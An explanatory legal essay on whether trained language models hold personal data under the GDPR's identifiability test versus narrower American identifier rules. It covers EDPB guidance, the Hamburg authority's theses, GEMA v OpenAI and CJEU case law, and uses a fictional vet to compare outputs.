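# What AI developers must prove about personal data in their models: the GDPR's identifiable-person test and the narrower American test

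## The two standards and what a trained model contains

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text, much of it copied from public web pages. Those pages contain a lot of information about real people, from contact details to forum posts about illness. A model can retain some of this information, and a user can sometimes extract it with a well-chosen question.

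If a stranger can prompt a model into revealing something about a person, what its developer must be able to show depends on which definition of personal information applies. European law protects any information about a person whom someone could realistically identify. Some American privacy rules protect only details that identify a person by themselves, such as a full name or a passport number. The same model could therefore pass the American test and fail the European one.

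### Identified, identifiable and identifying

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A person may be identifiable directly or indirectly, by a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier, or by factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. The information need not be private. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that personal data keeps its legal status after someone has published it on the open web.

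Nolte and colleagues call a person identified when the information itself reveals who they are, and identifiable when it does so only in combination with something else. In their example, browsing histories without names can still reveal a person to anyone who matches them with internet addresses or with the pattern of sites visited.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which unites the national data protection authorities and issues common guidance, interprets these words in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. A name can do this, and so can a combination of ordinary attributes. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking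 a dog" may describe only one person.

Without a limit, the GDPR's identifiable-person test would cover almost all information, since a determined enough investigator can connect most facts to someone. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, sets the limit. Information is anonymous, and outside the law, if nobody, including the controller, could identify the person by the "means reasonably likely to be used". Which means count depends on objective factors such as cost, time, available technology and the other information within reach. According to the EDPB, the EU's Court of Justice excludes means where the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality because identification would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or break the law. Information can therefore be anonymous even if the likelihood of identification is not zero.

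The draft guidelines make this limit fairly demanding. Means range from a web search to a complex statistical analysis, and include hiring someone else to do the work. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would bother, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A legal ban normally counts as a barrier, unless there is concrete evidence that people ignore it.

"Identifying information" usually means details that are enough by themselves to identify someone. This is the idea behind some American rules on personally identifiable information (PII), a term whose definition varies by statute. This narrower rule can be called the identifier standard, and the GDPR's rule the identifiability standard. For example, the phrase "the vet in that town" contains no identifier but can make a person identifiable.

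In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In its *Digital Omnibus* announcement, the EDPB joined the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, in strongly urging lawmakers to reject the change, which both expected to narrow the concept significantly. The member states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the current definition and adds wording on when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before talks with member states could proceed.

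Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the accountability rule, makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it does. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which in model training will usually be the developer.

### How text becomes weights, and how some of it comes back

A language model is a very large formula containing numbers called weights, often billions of them. Before training, the weights are close to random and the model's output is gibberish. Training repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable.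 After enough rounds, the developer can set the text aside and keep only the file of weights.

Most of this adjustment captures general patterns, such as grammar or the fact that vets treat animals. Some of it captures particular passages, which researchers call memorisation. General patterns in English cannot predict a stranger's email address, for example, so a model can predict it well only by retaining it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions that studies have linked to more memorisation or easier recovery: rare or unique sequences, text that appears many times, larger models and longer prompts. Some memorisation is useful, since a model that retained no particulars could not place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training text word for word.

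Unlike a database, the weights have no row for any one person that an engineer could look up, correct or delete. KC and colleagues argue that this causes much of the difficulty in applying people's rights of access and erasure. The same weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. The EDPB wrote in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (its weights). Engineers mostly learn what a model has retained by observing which inputs produce which outputs.

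A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. The model computes probabilities for the next word, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model does not search its training data. But if the prompt contains the opening words of a memorised passage, the rest of that passage may be by far the most probable continuation. Someone who already knows a person's name and half of their address therefore has a better chance of getting the other half. Recovering training text in this way, or by analysing the weights directly, is called extraction. Researchers have extracted names and contact details from models, including commercial chatbots.

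Membership inference is a more limited attack. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it, so the attacker compares the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on records it wasn't trained on. A positive result can itself reveal something private, such as that the person was a patient if the developer built the model from hospital files. Both attacks concern what training left in the weights, not the memory feature in many chatbots, which stores notes about a user that the user can usually read and delete.

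What an attacker can extract also depends on how they can access the model. A company that offers a model only as a service keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can filter answers, limit the number of requests, watch for suspicious patterns and replace the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the filters, send millions of prompts unobserved and inspect the weights directly, and the company cannot recall the copies. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB asks authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may do nothing to prevent extraction by someone who has the model. It also accepts that the same analysis could reach different conclusions for a model that only employees can access and one open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods.

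### Anna's post and four outputs

A fictional case makes the two standards easier to compare. Anna is the only vet in a small town. Some years ago she wrote about her epilepsy on a public forum, under her own name and with her email address. A developer copied the forum along with millions of other pages and trained a model on it. Users later obtain four outputs:

- Output A is Anna's email address.
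- Output B is the sentence "the vet in that town has epilepsy", with no name.
- Output C is a guess about Anna's health. Asked about her by name, the model answers that she probably has back trouble, as people who lift heavy animals often do. A model trained without her post would give the same answer.
- Output D is a false claim that Anna has a criminal conviction.

Output A is the easy case. An email address is an identifier, so it falls under both standards. A model is very unlikely to produce it by chance, so it is also good evidence that the weights retained part of her post.

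Output B contains nothing that meets the identifier standard, but it is personal data under the GDPR because someone could identify Anna from the sentence by means reasonably likely to be used. Her neighbours could do so without looking anything up, and a stranger would need only one web search for the town's veterinary practice. The sentence also discloses health information, which is more serious than an email address. Health information is a special category under Article 9 of the GDPR, and nobody may process it unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies.

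Output C looks more intrusive than output A but indicates less about the model. The EDPB gives a harmless example with the same structure. From the statement "green is a popular colour" one may guess that a man called Connor likes green. The guess is personal data because it is about Connor, but that does not make the general statement personal data. The draft guidelines offer a comparison for telling such guesses from real leaks, which can also be applied to Anna. Suppose one model is trained on the whole training text, T, and another on T′, the same text with everything about her removed, including remarks by other people. If the model trained on T′ supports the guess about Anna's back just as well as the model trained on T, the guess came from information about the population at large. The result should differ for the epilepsy claim, since nothing about vets in general suggests epilepsy.

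The comparison is simple in principle but expensive, because it may require training a large model twice. The EDPB also lets developers trace how the model arrived at the inference or, if neither the comparison nor tracing is possible, show that general knowledge would have been enough to make it. It warns that a harmless guess may still help someone identify a person when combined with other information. Anyone who acts on output C, such as an insurer, is handling information about Anna regardless of what the weights contain.

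Output D is false, but false information about a person can still be personal data under the GDPR. The EDPB refers to extracting "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from models, and attributes the inaccurate kind to statistical inference. Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. It is much less clear what D shows about the weights. No page in the training text reported a conviction, so a developer who searched that text for a match would find none. The claim might come from some association with Anna's name that training left in the weights, or the model might produce the same sentence about almost anyone. Distinguishing these possibilities would require something like the comparison with T′.

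### Whether the law applies, and what the developer owes

Debates about cases like Anna's often fail to separate whether data protection law applies to the weights from what evidence the developer must produce.

Anna's forum post is personal data, and copying it into a training set is processing, which Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines to include practically any operation on such data, from collection to erasure. Her email address is also personal data when the model shows it to a stranger. European authorities have disagreed about whether the model's weights are personal data. If they are, then storing the file, uploading it to a public repository, downloading it and training it further are all processing, as Nolte and colleagues argue, and each needs a legal basis. If they are not, the file can circulate freely, although particular outputs may still fall under the GDPR.

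The developer's evidence matters whether or not the model contains personal data. If the developer claims that its model is anonymous, the EDPB tells authorities to accept this only on sufficient evidence that nobody using reasonable means can extract personal data related to the training data, and that the model's outputs do not relate to the people in that data. An authority that cannot confirm the claim after reading the documentation may conclude that the developer has breached the accountability rule, even if it has not found Anna's epilepsy in the weights. A developer could in principle build a model that retains nothing about anybody and still fail because it tested too little or kept no records. Even if the developer proves anonymity, it needs a legal basis for the anonymisation in the EDPB's view, because making personal data anonymous is itself processing, and it should keep the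 documentation afterwards.

The choice of standard determines how much a developer must prove. To meet the identifier standard, a developer could search a model's outputs for email addresses, phone numbers and names, which software does reasonably well. The identifiability standard also covers sentences like output B. No one can list all such sentences in advance, because whether a description singles out one person depends on the town and on what other people already know.

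Views also differ on when the duty begins. KC and colleagues describe one view on which memorisation is part of processing and needs a lawful basis from the start, even if nobody ever asks the model about the vet. On another, memorisation resembles a file in a system that no one has yet breached, and the developer must keep the risk of extraction low. They take a position between the two, that the developer must justify the memorisation itself and that the harm grows as the information becomes accessible, or can be inferred, outside the setting where the person disclosed it. For Anna, that setting was a forum where she chose to write about her epilepsy.

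## The view that model weights hold no personal data

If a model's weights contain no personal data, its developer has nothing to prove about them, whichever definition of personal information applies. The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg, HmbBfDI for short, made the fullest case for this view in July 2024, in a discussion paper called *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It put forward three theses:

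- Storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model stores no personal data. A system built around the model may still process personal data, particularly in its output, and must then comply.
- People cannot direct their rights of access, correction and erasure at the model itself. They can direct them at the inputs and outputs of the system.
- Developers must train models lawfully, but a breach during training does not make it unlawful to use the model in a system afterwards.

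The theses depend on separating the model from the system around it. Besides the model, a chatbot has a user interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and often a database or web search that adds text to the user's prompt. HmbBfDI accepts that such a system can handle personal data at several of these points. It denies only that storing the model on a server counts as handling personal data.

### The argument from tokens

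Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually shorter than words and longer than letters. HmbBfDI gives the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. Inside the model, each token is only a number. The same tokens appear in unrelated sentences. For example, "gel" is part of both "gelogen" ("lied") and "gelb" ("yellow").

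Training then gives each token a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that sets its position relative to other tokens. Embeddings can reflect, for example, that in some contexts "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for "effort". HmbBfDI considers this a fact about the German language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. In its view, no part of the model contains her name, and when the name appears in an answer, the model has assembled it from fragments, like the rest of its output, rather than looked it up.

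The legal argument concerns the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. HmbBfDI reviews what the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data: internet addresses, exam answers, a legal memo on a residence application, vehicle identification numbers, and character strings that record a web user's advertising preferences. It argues that each of these serves to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. In its view, tokens and embeddings lack this "direct, targeted association", so they do not relate to anybody, and it no longer matters what means are available for identifying people.

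HmbBfDI accepts that attackers have sometimes made models reproduce training data. Its fallback argument is that such extraction would not count under the Court of Justice's limit on means of identification. It argues that a match may be a coincidence, that attacks take skill and time, and that confirming a match requires the original training text, which developers rarely publish. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may also break German criminal law. When researchers reported an attack that cost only 200 dollars, HmbBfDI replied that this covered the 25 million queries but not the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

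The argument from tokens would hold even if personal data became easy to extract from a model. The fallback argument depends on how hard extraction currently is, so it can become false as methods improve, and a developer relying on it would need evidence that extraction is still hard.

Denmark's data protection authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023, in guidance on the use of AI by public bodies. As HmbBfDI summarises it, the Danish authority compared a model with a statistical report. A report compiled from thousands of personal records is not itself personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures. The comparison fits the general patterns a model learns, such as those behind the guess about Anna's back.

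### What the developer still owes, and Anna's case

Under this view, developers must still comply with the GDPR. A developer needs a legal basis for training on Anna's forum post and must respect her rights while doing so. HmbBfDI advises companies that train an existing model further on their own data to use as little personal data as possible, and to prefer synthetic data where suitable. A chatbot's operator must be able to answer requests for access, correction and erasure, at least for inputs and outputs. The operator should also keep the developer's safeguards against extraction and add its own, such as filters.

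The developer's burden of proof therefore concerns the training process. The developer must be able to document its legal basis and how it handles people's requests. It does not have to attack its own model, measure memorisation or compare models trained with and without Anna's data. A company that buys the model does not have to investigate how the developer trained it.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) applies the GDPR's definition to outputs, so the email address and the sentence about the vet with epilepsy both count as personal data once a chatbot displays them. On this view, Anna could ask the chatbot's operator to suppress both, but she could not demand that the developer remove anything from the weights.

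The view fits outputs C and D better. The model produced the guess about her back and the false conviction without a matching record, which is roughly how HmbBfDI describes all output. In HmbBfDI's own example of a request, someone types their name into a chatbot and gets false information back. That person can demand correction of the output, but HmbBfDI holds that the GDPR's accuracy principle does not apply to the model.

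### Objections and replies

One objection is that a model cannot repeat a long, unusual text unless it has retained it in some form. The token argument does not refute this, because it would apply equally to a printed page. No single letter in a sentence about Mia Müller carries information about her, and the same letters appear in countless other sentences. The sentence is about her because of the order of its letters, and in a model, the weights determine which order is probable. HmbBfDI's illustration uses pairs of tokens, but a language model takes all the preceding text into account, so a prompt containing Anna's name and the name of the forum might still produce her email address.

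The fallback argument has also become harder to defend. In a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), the law professor Paulina Pesch writes that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pre-trained language models. With chatbots, a prompt as simple as "Who is…" can be enough. She argues that existing research contradicts general claims that extraction is especially difficult, and that these claims ignore future methods. HmbBfDI's point about coincidence still applies to short or predictable outputs such as C, but it does not explain a complete email address well.

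A related objection is that encrypted or compressed data can still be personal, so converting text into numbers does not make it any less personal. HmbBfDI replies that encryption is reversible, since each plaintext corresponds to one ciphertext and the right key restores all of it. No key restores a model's whole training set, which is a good reason not to call a model an encrypted copy of the web. But losing most of the other text does not protect Anna if a prompt can recover her post.

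In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm accept that models technically do not store personal data, but argue that the GDPR defines personal data by function. In a 2007 opinion, the EDPB's predecessor explained that information can relate to a person through its content, the purpose of its use or its effect on them, and that any one of these is enough. Moerel and Storm say HmbBfDI considers only content. If typing a name into a chatbot produces information about that person, the effect is present whatever form the tokens take.

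Moerel and Storm draw a parallel with search engines. The Court of Justice held a search engine's operator responsible because a list of results for someone's name can seriously affect their privacy, without asking whether the search engine stores the pages it lists. They object to the Danish comparison for the same reason, since nobody can query a statistical report by name. If a developer offers its model only through an online connection, the companies building on it often cannot change what it outputs about someone. Making only those companies answer Anna's request could leave her without a remedy.

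This is a strong argument for making developers responsible for outputs, but it is weaker as an argument about weights because it depends on people using the model. A file that nobody runs has no effect on Anna, and the HmbBfDI already accepts that the GDPR covers outputs.

### Song lyrics in the weights: GEMA v OpenAI

The clearest German ruling on storage comes from copyright law. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court largely ruled in its favour in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (11 November 2025). The lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT, without web search, questions such as what a song's lyrics were, and it had returned the lyrics with some changes.

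According to the headnotes of the published judgment, a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. Memorisation in the model is then a reproduction under German copyright law, because the work has a fixed physical form and people can perceive it indirectly. It is enough if the work is present in the model after training has broken it down into parameters, so nobody has to find a separate block of data for each song. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court also found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that it did not matter that the model holds them only as probability values.

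The judgment's account of the facts also weakens HmbBfDI's claim that only someone with the training data can confirm a leak. According to that account, researchers can establish without the data whether an output contains memorised text, by combining measures of each token's probability and the model's certainty about it.

The law firm Simmons & Simmons defended the Hamburg view on the day of the ruling, before the court had published its full reasoning. In *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), the firm argues that an output comes from the prompt as well as the training, and that memorisation would require specific stored data. The court had compared language models to MP3 files, which also do not keep an exact copy of a song. The firm rejects this comparison because an MP3 always plays the same way, while a model's answers vary. However, much of that variation comes from a setting, and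 the judgment explains that a program can be set to choose the most probable token every time.

Courts and scholars disagree about whether models store the works they were trained on. A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided in Getty Images v Stability AI that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (as quoted by Simmons & Simmons). Förster (2026), a law professor, reports that the German scholar Hofmann finds the Munich court's reasoning on storage convincing at its core, while another German scholar, Peukert, objects that parameters do not represent any particular work.

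OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss advisory firm MME (2026). The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court at the end of July 2026. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the question.

### How far a copyright ruling reaches

The Munich court ruled on copyright and did not decide anything about personal data. Its test was whether someone had fixed a protected work in a form from which others can perceive it, whereas the GDPR's test is whether information relates to a person whom someone could realistically identify. A data protection authority can adopt the court's factual finding, that particular texts may remain in weights and be reproduced in response to ordinary questions, without adopting its legal conclusion. That finding contradicts HmbBfDI's premise that only general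 patterns remain and its suggestion that reproduction typically takes a targeted attack.

A model that has memorised song lyrics has not necessarily memorised Anna's post. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and the lyrics of a hit song appear on many websites, whereas Anna wrote her post once, on one forum. GEMA also sued over nine known texts that it could compare line by line with the model's output. Finding out what a model retains about millions of private individuals is much harder.

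A copyright finding can also be too narrow for data protection. A model that paraphrases Anna's post as "the vet in that town has epilepsy" may copy none of her wording and still disclose her illness. The English ruling therefore does not settle the question in HmbBfDI's favour either.

### Whether Hamburg still holds the view

In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejected a general answer and told authorities to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. HmbBfDI helped draft the opinion but admitted in its annual report for that year, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), that its proposals had not always prevailed. It called the new test demanding and wrote that models did not generally meet it in practice. It also thought that, in some respects, the opinion raised more questions than it answered about current large language models.

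The next sign of a change came at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne on Meta's plan to train AI on its users' public posts. Pesch reports that, according to two independent sources, HmbBfDI expressly gave up its view at the hearing. The court's minutes record that the authority made a statement but do not give its content. That May, in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), HmbBfDI told users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that its influence cannot be removed. This wording is compatible with the first thesis if "influence" means only general patterns, but it is an odd description of a model that retains nothing about anyone.

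In its annual report for 2025, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the authority writes that it now applies the EDPB's opinion, which replaces the Hamburg theses as a contribution to the debate. It does not concede that its description of tokens was wrong, and it concentrates its supervision on safeguards in the system around the model.

Its casework has changed more clearly. When it audited LLMoin, a chatbot for Hamburg's civil service, it used the EDPB's opinion to consider how unlawful training might affect later use. In its third thesis, it had denied any such effect. It also checked whether filters and built-in instructions sufficiently limited the extraction of personal data, and concluded that they did for a tool that only city staff can use.

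## The view that a model is personal data if people can be identified from it

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data falls outside the definition of personal data "in all cases". The Danish and Hamburg authorities had already said that it does. In December 2024 the EDPB issued an opinion that such a model may or may not be personal data, so authorities have to assess each one individually. The Hamburg authority, HmbBfDI, now applies this opinion.

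### How the EDPB gets from training data to a test

Models generally draw inferences, often about people who were not in the training data. For example, a hospital might train one on old patient files to predict how new patients will recover. But some developers build a model to give out information about the people in its training data. The EDPB gives two examples: a voice model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic them, and a model meant to answer questions about a specific person with data from its training. Such a model has to contain personal data to work as intended, so its developer cannot claim that it is anonymous.

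General chatbots are hard to classify. Their developers want them to answer questions about heads of government and film stars, and the chatbots rely partly on training data for the answers. A broad reading of the EDPB's second example would cover every chatbot. The EDPB probably did not intend this, because it discusses research on extracting data from language models under the test for all other models.

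That test begins with the EDPB's point that training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. The EDPB adds that information can relate to a person even if only software can read it. This answers Hamburg's argument from tokens, which relied on the form the information takes inside the model. For the EDPB, what matters is whether anyone can recover it. Two things must both be very unlikely, for any data subject (the GDPR's term for a person whom data is about):

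- **Direct extraction:** someone obtains personal data about people in the training data from the model itself, with little or no use of prompts. This includes statistical methods.
- **Queries:** someone obtains such data from the model's answers, "intentionally or not".

A developer must meet both conditions, so filtering a model's answers is not enough if people can get the weights. The words "intentionally or not" also widen the test considerably. Hamburg's fallback argument concerned a skilled attacker sending millions of queries, but the EDPB also counts a pet owner who asks about vets in the town and accidentally learns about Anna's epilepsy.

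The EDPB tells authorities to expect that a model will need a thorough evaluation. The reason is 2014 guidance from its predecessor, which asks whether someone could single out a person in a dataset, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. A dataset is anonymous if none of these is possible. Otherwise, the actual risk needs a closer look. Models usually contain no records to single out or link, but people can draw inferences from them, for example about who was in the training data, so a model will rarely qualify as anonymous on these three questions alone. It may still be found anonymous after the full evaluation.

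The results should vary, because models differ in how much they retain. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that the few coefficients of a linear regression, a very simple model, are just summary statistics. A model with billions of weights has room for details of individual records. In their account, a trained model may be anything from a statistical summary to a copy of the original records. Denmark's comparison with a statistical report is accurate for models at the summary end of this range.

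### Who might try, and with what means

"Insignificant" depends on what people could realistically do. The EDPB lists objective factors for deciding which means are reasonably likely:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual the individual records are
- the context in which the developer releases or uses the model, such as limits on who has access
- the additional information that would allow identification and that a person could get hold of
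- the cost and time of getting that information
- the technology available at the time, and how it is developing

Authorities also have to consider the different kinds of people who might identify someone. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB lists the person's friends, neighbours and colleagues, rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. Not all of them matter in every case. Neighbours, for example, often know a lot about the person but have no access to the data, while a criminal may have access but know nothing about the people in it.

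This is why the test is harder to meet for a public model than for an internal one. A company knows its own employees, and can log what they do and limit the tools they have. The developer of a public model must account for more attackers and stronger attacks. Licence terms help only a little, because in the draft guidelines the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, and accepts it only as a complement to technical measures. A clause forbidding users to extract personal data would not by itself make a downloadable model anonymous.

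Weights that pass the test when a developer publishes them could also fail it later. The EDPB expects the likelihood of identification to rise as techniques improve and more information becomes available. If it is no longer insignificant, the data counts as personal again, and by then thousands of people may have copies of the weights.

The test may still be hard to meet when a model is kept internal, because authorities must also consider people without authorised access. In one example in the draft, a media company shares data that can be linked to named people only through its own files. The recipient cannot identify anyone, but the media company's network security is becoming outdated and hackers have broken into similar companies, so the data is not anonymous to those hackers. The same reasoning would apply to an internal model on a badly protected server.

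### Breyer and OC v Commission

The word "insignificant" comes from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), in Patrick Breyer's case. Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions, which stored the time of each visit, the page, any search terms and the visitor's internet address. The address was dynamic (it changed with each new connection), so only Breyer's internet provider could tell who had used it. He sued to stop the storage. German scholars disagreed about whether such an address was personal data if anyone could identify the visitor from it, or only if the website operator could.

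In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU reasoned that the word "indirectly" in the definition of personal data suggests that information need not identify a person by itself. Nor must one party hold all the information needed to identify them. But combining the information must be a means reasonably likely to be used, which rules out illegal methods and efforts so disproportionate that the risk of identification is insignificant. In Germany, the website operator could apparently ask the authorities to obtain a visitor's identity from the internet provider after a cyberattack. That made the visitors' IP addresses personal data for the operator, subject to checks by the German court.

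The second case concerned a description in words. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, announced that it had uncovered fraud by a Greek scientist. Its press release did not name her, but said that she was young, that her project had received a grant of about 1.1 million euros through a Greek university, and that her father worked at that university. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. She sued for damages, and the EU's General Court dismissed the claim because, in its view, the press release did not identify her to an average reader, and the journalist was a specialist who already knew about her.

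The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), usually cited as OC v Commission, rejected this reasoning. Investigating authorities write press releases for journalists, so the General Court should not have distinguished journalists from average readers. OC's gender, nationality, father's job, grant and university could together reveal her to people in her field. Strangers could find her too, because the funding agency's website described about 70 projects hosted in Greece, with details such as the project manager's name. Searching these descriptions did not require disproportionate effort, particularly as an accusation of fraud makes people curious. She did not have to prove that anyone had identified her, but the court also held that the journalist's success in doing so did not by itself make the press release personal data.

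These judgments support the EDPB's test, though the EDPB extends their reasoning to extraction. In both cases the information was already visible, and the only uncertainty was whom it concerned. With a language model, someone first has to extract the information. Anna's email address would identify her immediately, but a stranger may be unable to make the model produce it. The EDPB therefore applies the standard of "reasonably likely" means to extraction as well as identification. This extension is sensible, since nobody can identify Anna from a sentence that nobody can obtain. It also helps developers, because otherwise any trace of her post in the weights might count as personal data, however hard it was to recover.

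### The academic case that the model itself is personal data

The argument is older than large chatbots. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) started from research on attacks that recover training data. In one type, called model inversion, an attacker who already has some information about people in the training data uses the model to learn more about them. Researchers who knew some demographic details about patients could work out their genetic markers from models that select doses of a common anticoagulant, although critics dispute that this was a privacy breach. In another study, researchers reconstructed faces from a face recognition system well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95 percent accuracy.

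Veale and colleagues compared a vulnerable model with pseudonymised data, such as a hospital file that lists patients by code while a separate list matches the codes to names. The GDPR still treats the coded file as personal data because someone can use the list to identify the patients. In the analogy, the model is the coded file and the attacker's existing information is the list. Veale and colleagues raised the question partly because companies were starting to trade trained models instead of the underlying data, and nobody had data protection rights or duties concerning a model between the end of its training and a decision to use it.

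They called this a "probing experiment" and warned that they knew of no documented attacks outside research. That caution matters less under the CJEU's case law, since the scientist in OC v Commission didn't have to show that anyone had identified her. The analogy to a coded hospital file has another weakness. The file has an entry for every patient, and the list of names identifies them all, but a model trained on web text may reveal a lot about one person and nothing about another. The comparison therefore works only for people whose information someone can recover from the model.

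Nolte, Finck and Meding apply the argument to language models. In their view, a model that has memorised personal data is itself personal data if someone can extract it in a way that makes identification reasonably likely. Nolte and colleagues give four reasons for rejecting the Hamburg and Danish position:

- The format of the data is irrelevant. A photograph saved as a JPEG file is personal data although no one can recognise a face in the raw file.
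- Unlike a statistical report, a model can be queried with someone's name, a point that Moerel and Storm also make.
- Data does not have to be accurate to be personal. A blurred picture or a partly wrong detail can still identify someone.
- Their own experiment showed, in their view, that models store personal data and that engineers can edit it.

The experiment used GPT-J 6B, an openly available model with about six billion weights, and a technique for editing individual facts in a model's weights. Before the edit, the model completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Trump". Afterwards it answered "Macron", and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But when asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump".

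This is good evidence that facts about a person can be located in the weights and partly changed. It is weaker evidence about Anna, because the experiment used a very famous man whose name appears on an enormous number of web pages. The researchers chose him to avoid exposing a private person. They say that the argument works for any personal data, but the experiment doesn't show that a model retains a fact somebody posted once.

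Nolte and colleagues also go further than the EDPB. They interpret its opinion to mean that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data, and say that a model is anonymous only if it is impossible to single out, link or infer information. The EDPB wrote only that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, and it requires the likelihood to be insignificant, not zero. Nolte and colleagues are more convincing when they answer developers who complain that they cannot find or delete one person's data in a model. They reply that difficulty in complying with a law does not show that the law doesn't apply.

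### Does one person's data decide for the whole model?

The most demanding words in the EDPB's test are "any data subject". Suppose a developer trains a model on text about 100 million people, and a capable attacker has a one in a million chance of extracting something about each of them. Each person's risk looks negligible, but the attacker should succeed with about 100 people and is practically certain to succeed with at least one. The model might pass if the test applies to each person separately, but it fails if the test requires that nobody be at risk.

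The wording fits the first reading better. The EDPB wrote in its draft guidelines that the likelihood must be insignificant for all individuals in a dataset, though they need not all have equal protection. But the first reading doesn't help many models pass, because memorisation puts some people at more risk than others. The weights are fixed after training, so in the example the model may reproduce the details of 100 particular people almost every time someone enters the right prompt, and nothing about anyone else. The "one in a million" figure then reflects the fact that the developer doesn't know who these people are. Their own risk is high, so the model fails for them under either reading.

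Even so, a single successful extraction isn't necessarily decisive. The CJEU did not treat the journalist's discovery as sufficient, and went on to examine how hard it was to identify the scientist. An authority should also examine how hard an extraction was. If researchers needed months of work and a copy of the original training text to recover one address, they may not have used means reasonably likely to be used. If they only had to type an ordinary question, the developer can't defend the model by replying that millions of other people can't be identified from it. According to Brännvall and colleagues, an identification technique can be successful under the draft guidelines even if it works against only one person.

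Part of this follows directly from the GDPR, which defines personal data as information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person", in the singular. Anna is still protected even if the model retained nothing about her neighbours. The EDPB cites both CJEU judgments for the word "insignificant", but it cites nothing for "any data subject", and each case concerned a single claimant. The GDPR has no express rule on how to classify a file that contains personal data about a few people and harmless patterns from everyone else.

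The EDPB's draft guidelines fill this gap with a rule that a dataset mixing personal and anonymous data counts as containing personal data unless its holder handles the parts separately. The rule is mild for a spreadsheet, since the holder can delete the few risky rows and publish the rest. A developer usually can't do that with weights, because the numbers that help produce Anna's address also help produce unrelated sentences. Anyone who copies the model copies whatever it retained about her. The GDPR protects each person, but the idea that one person's data can determine the status of the whole model is the EDPB's interpretation. That interpretation is reasonable, but it is a much greater burden for models than for the tables for which data protection lawyers developed the idea. The EDPB's opinions guide the authorities, and a court could still interpret the GDPR differently.

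A stronger objection is that developers may have to prove something about each individual that their tests can establish only for the group. Tests that simulate attacks usually get their statistical power by combining results from many records. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If it examines 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance even if the model leaks nothing. A few more flags would not stand out, so the test could miss a leak affecting several people in every thousand. Testing one person's record often gives a result too uncertain to show that the risk is insignificant.

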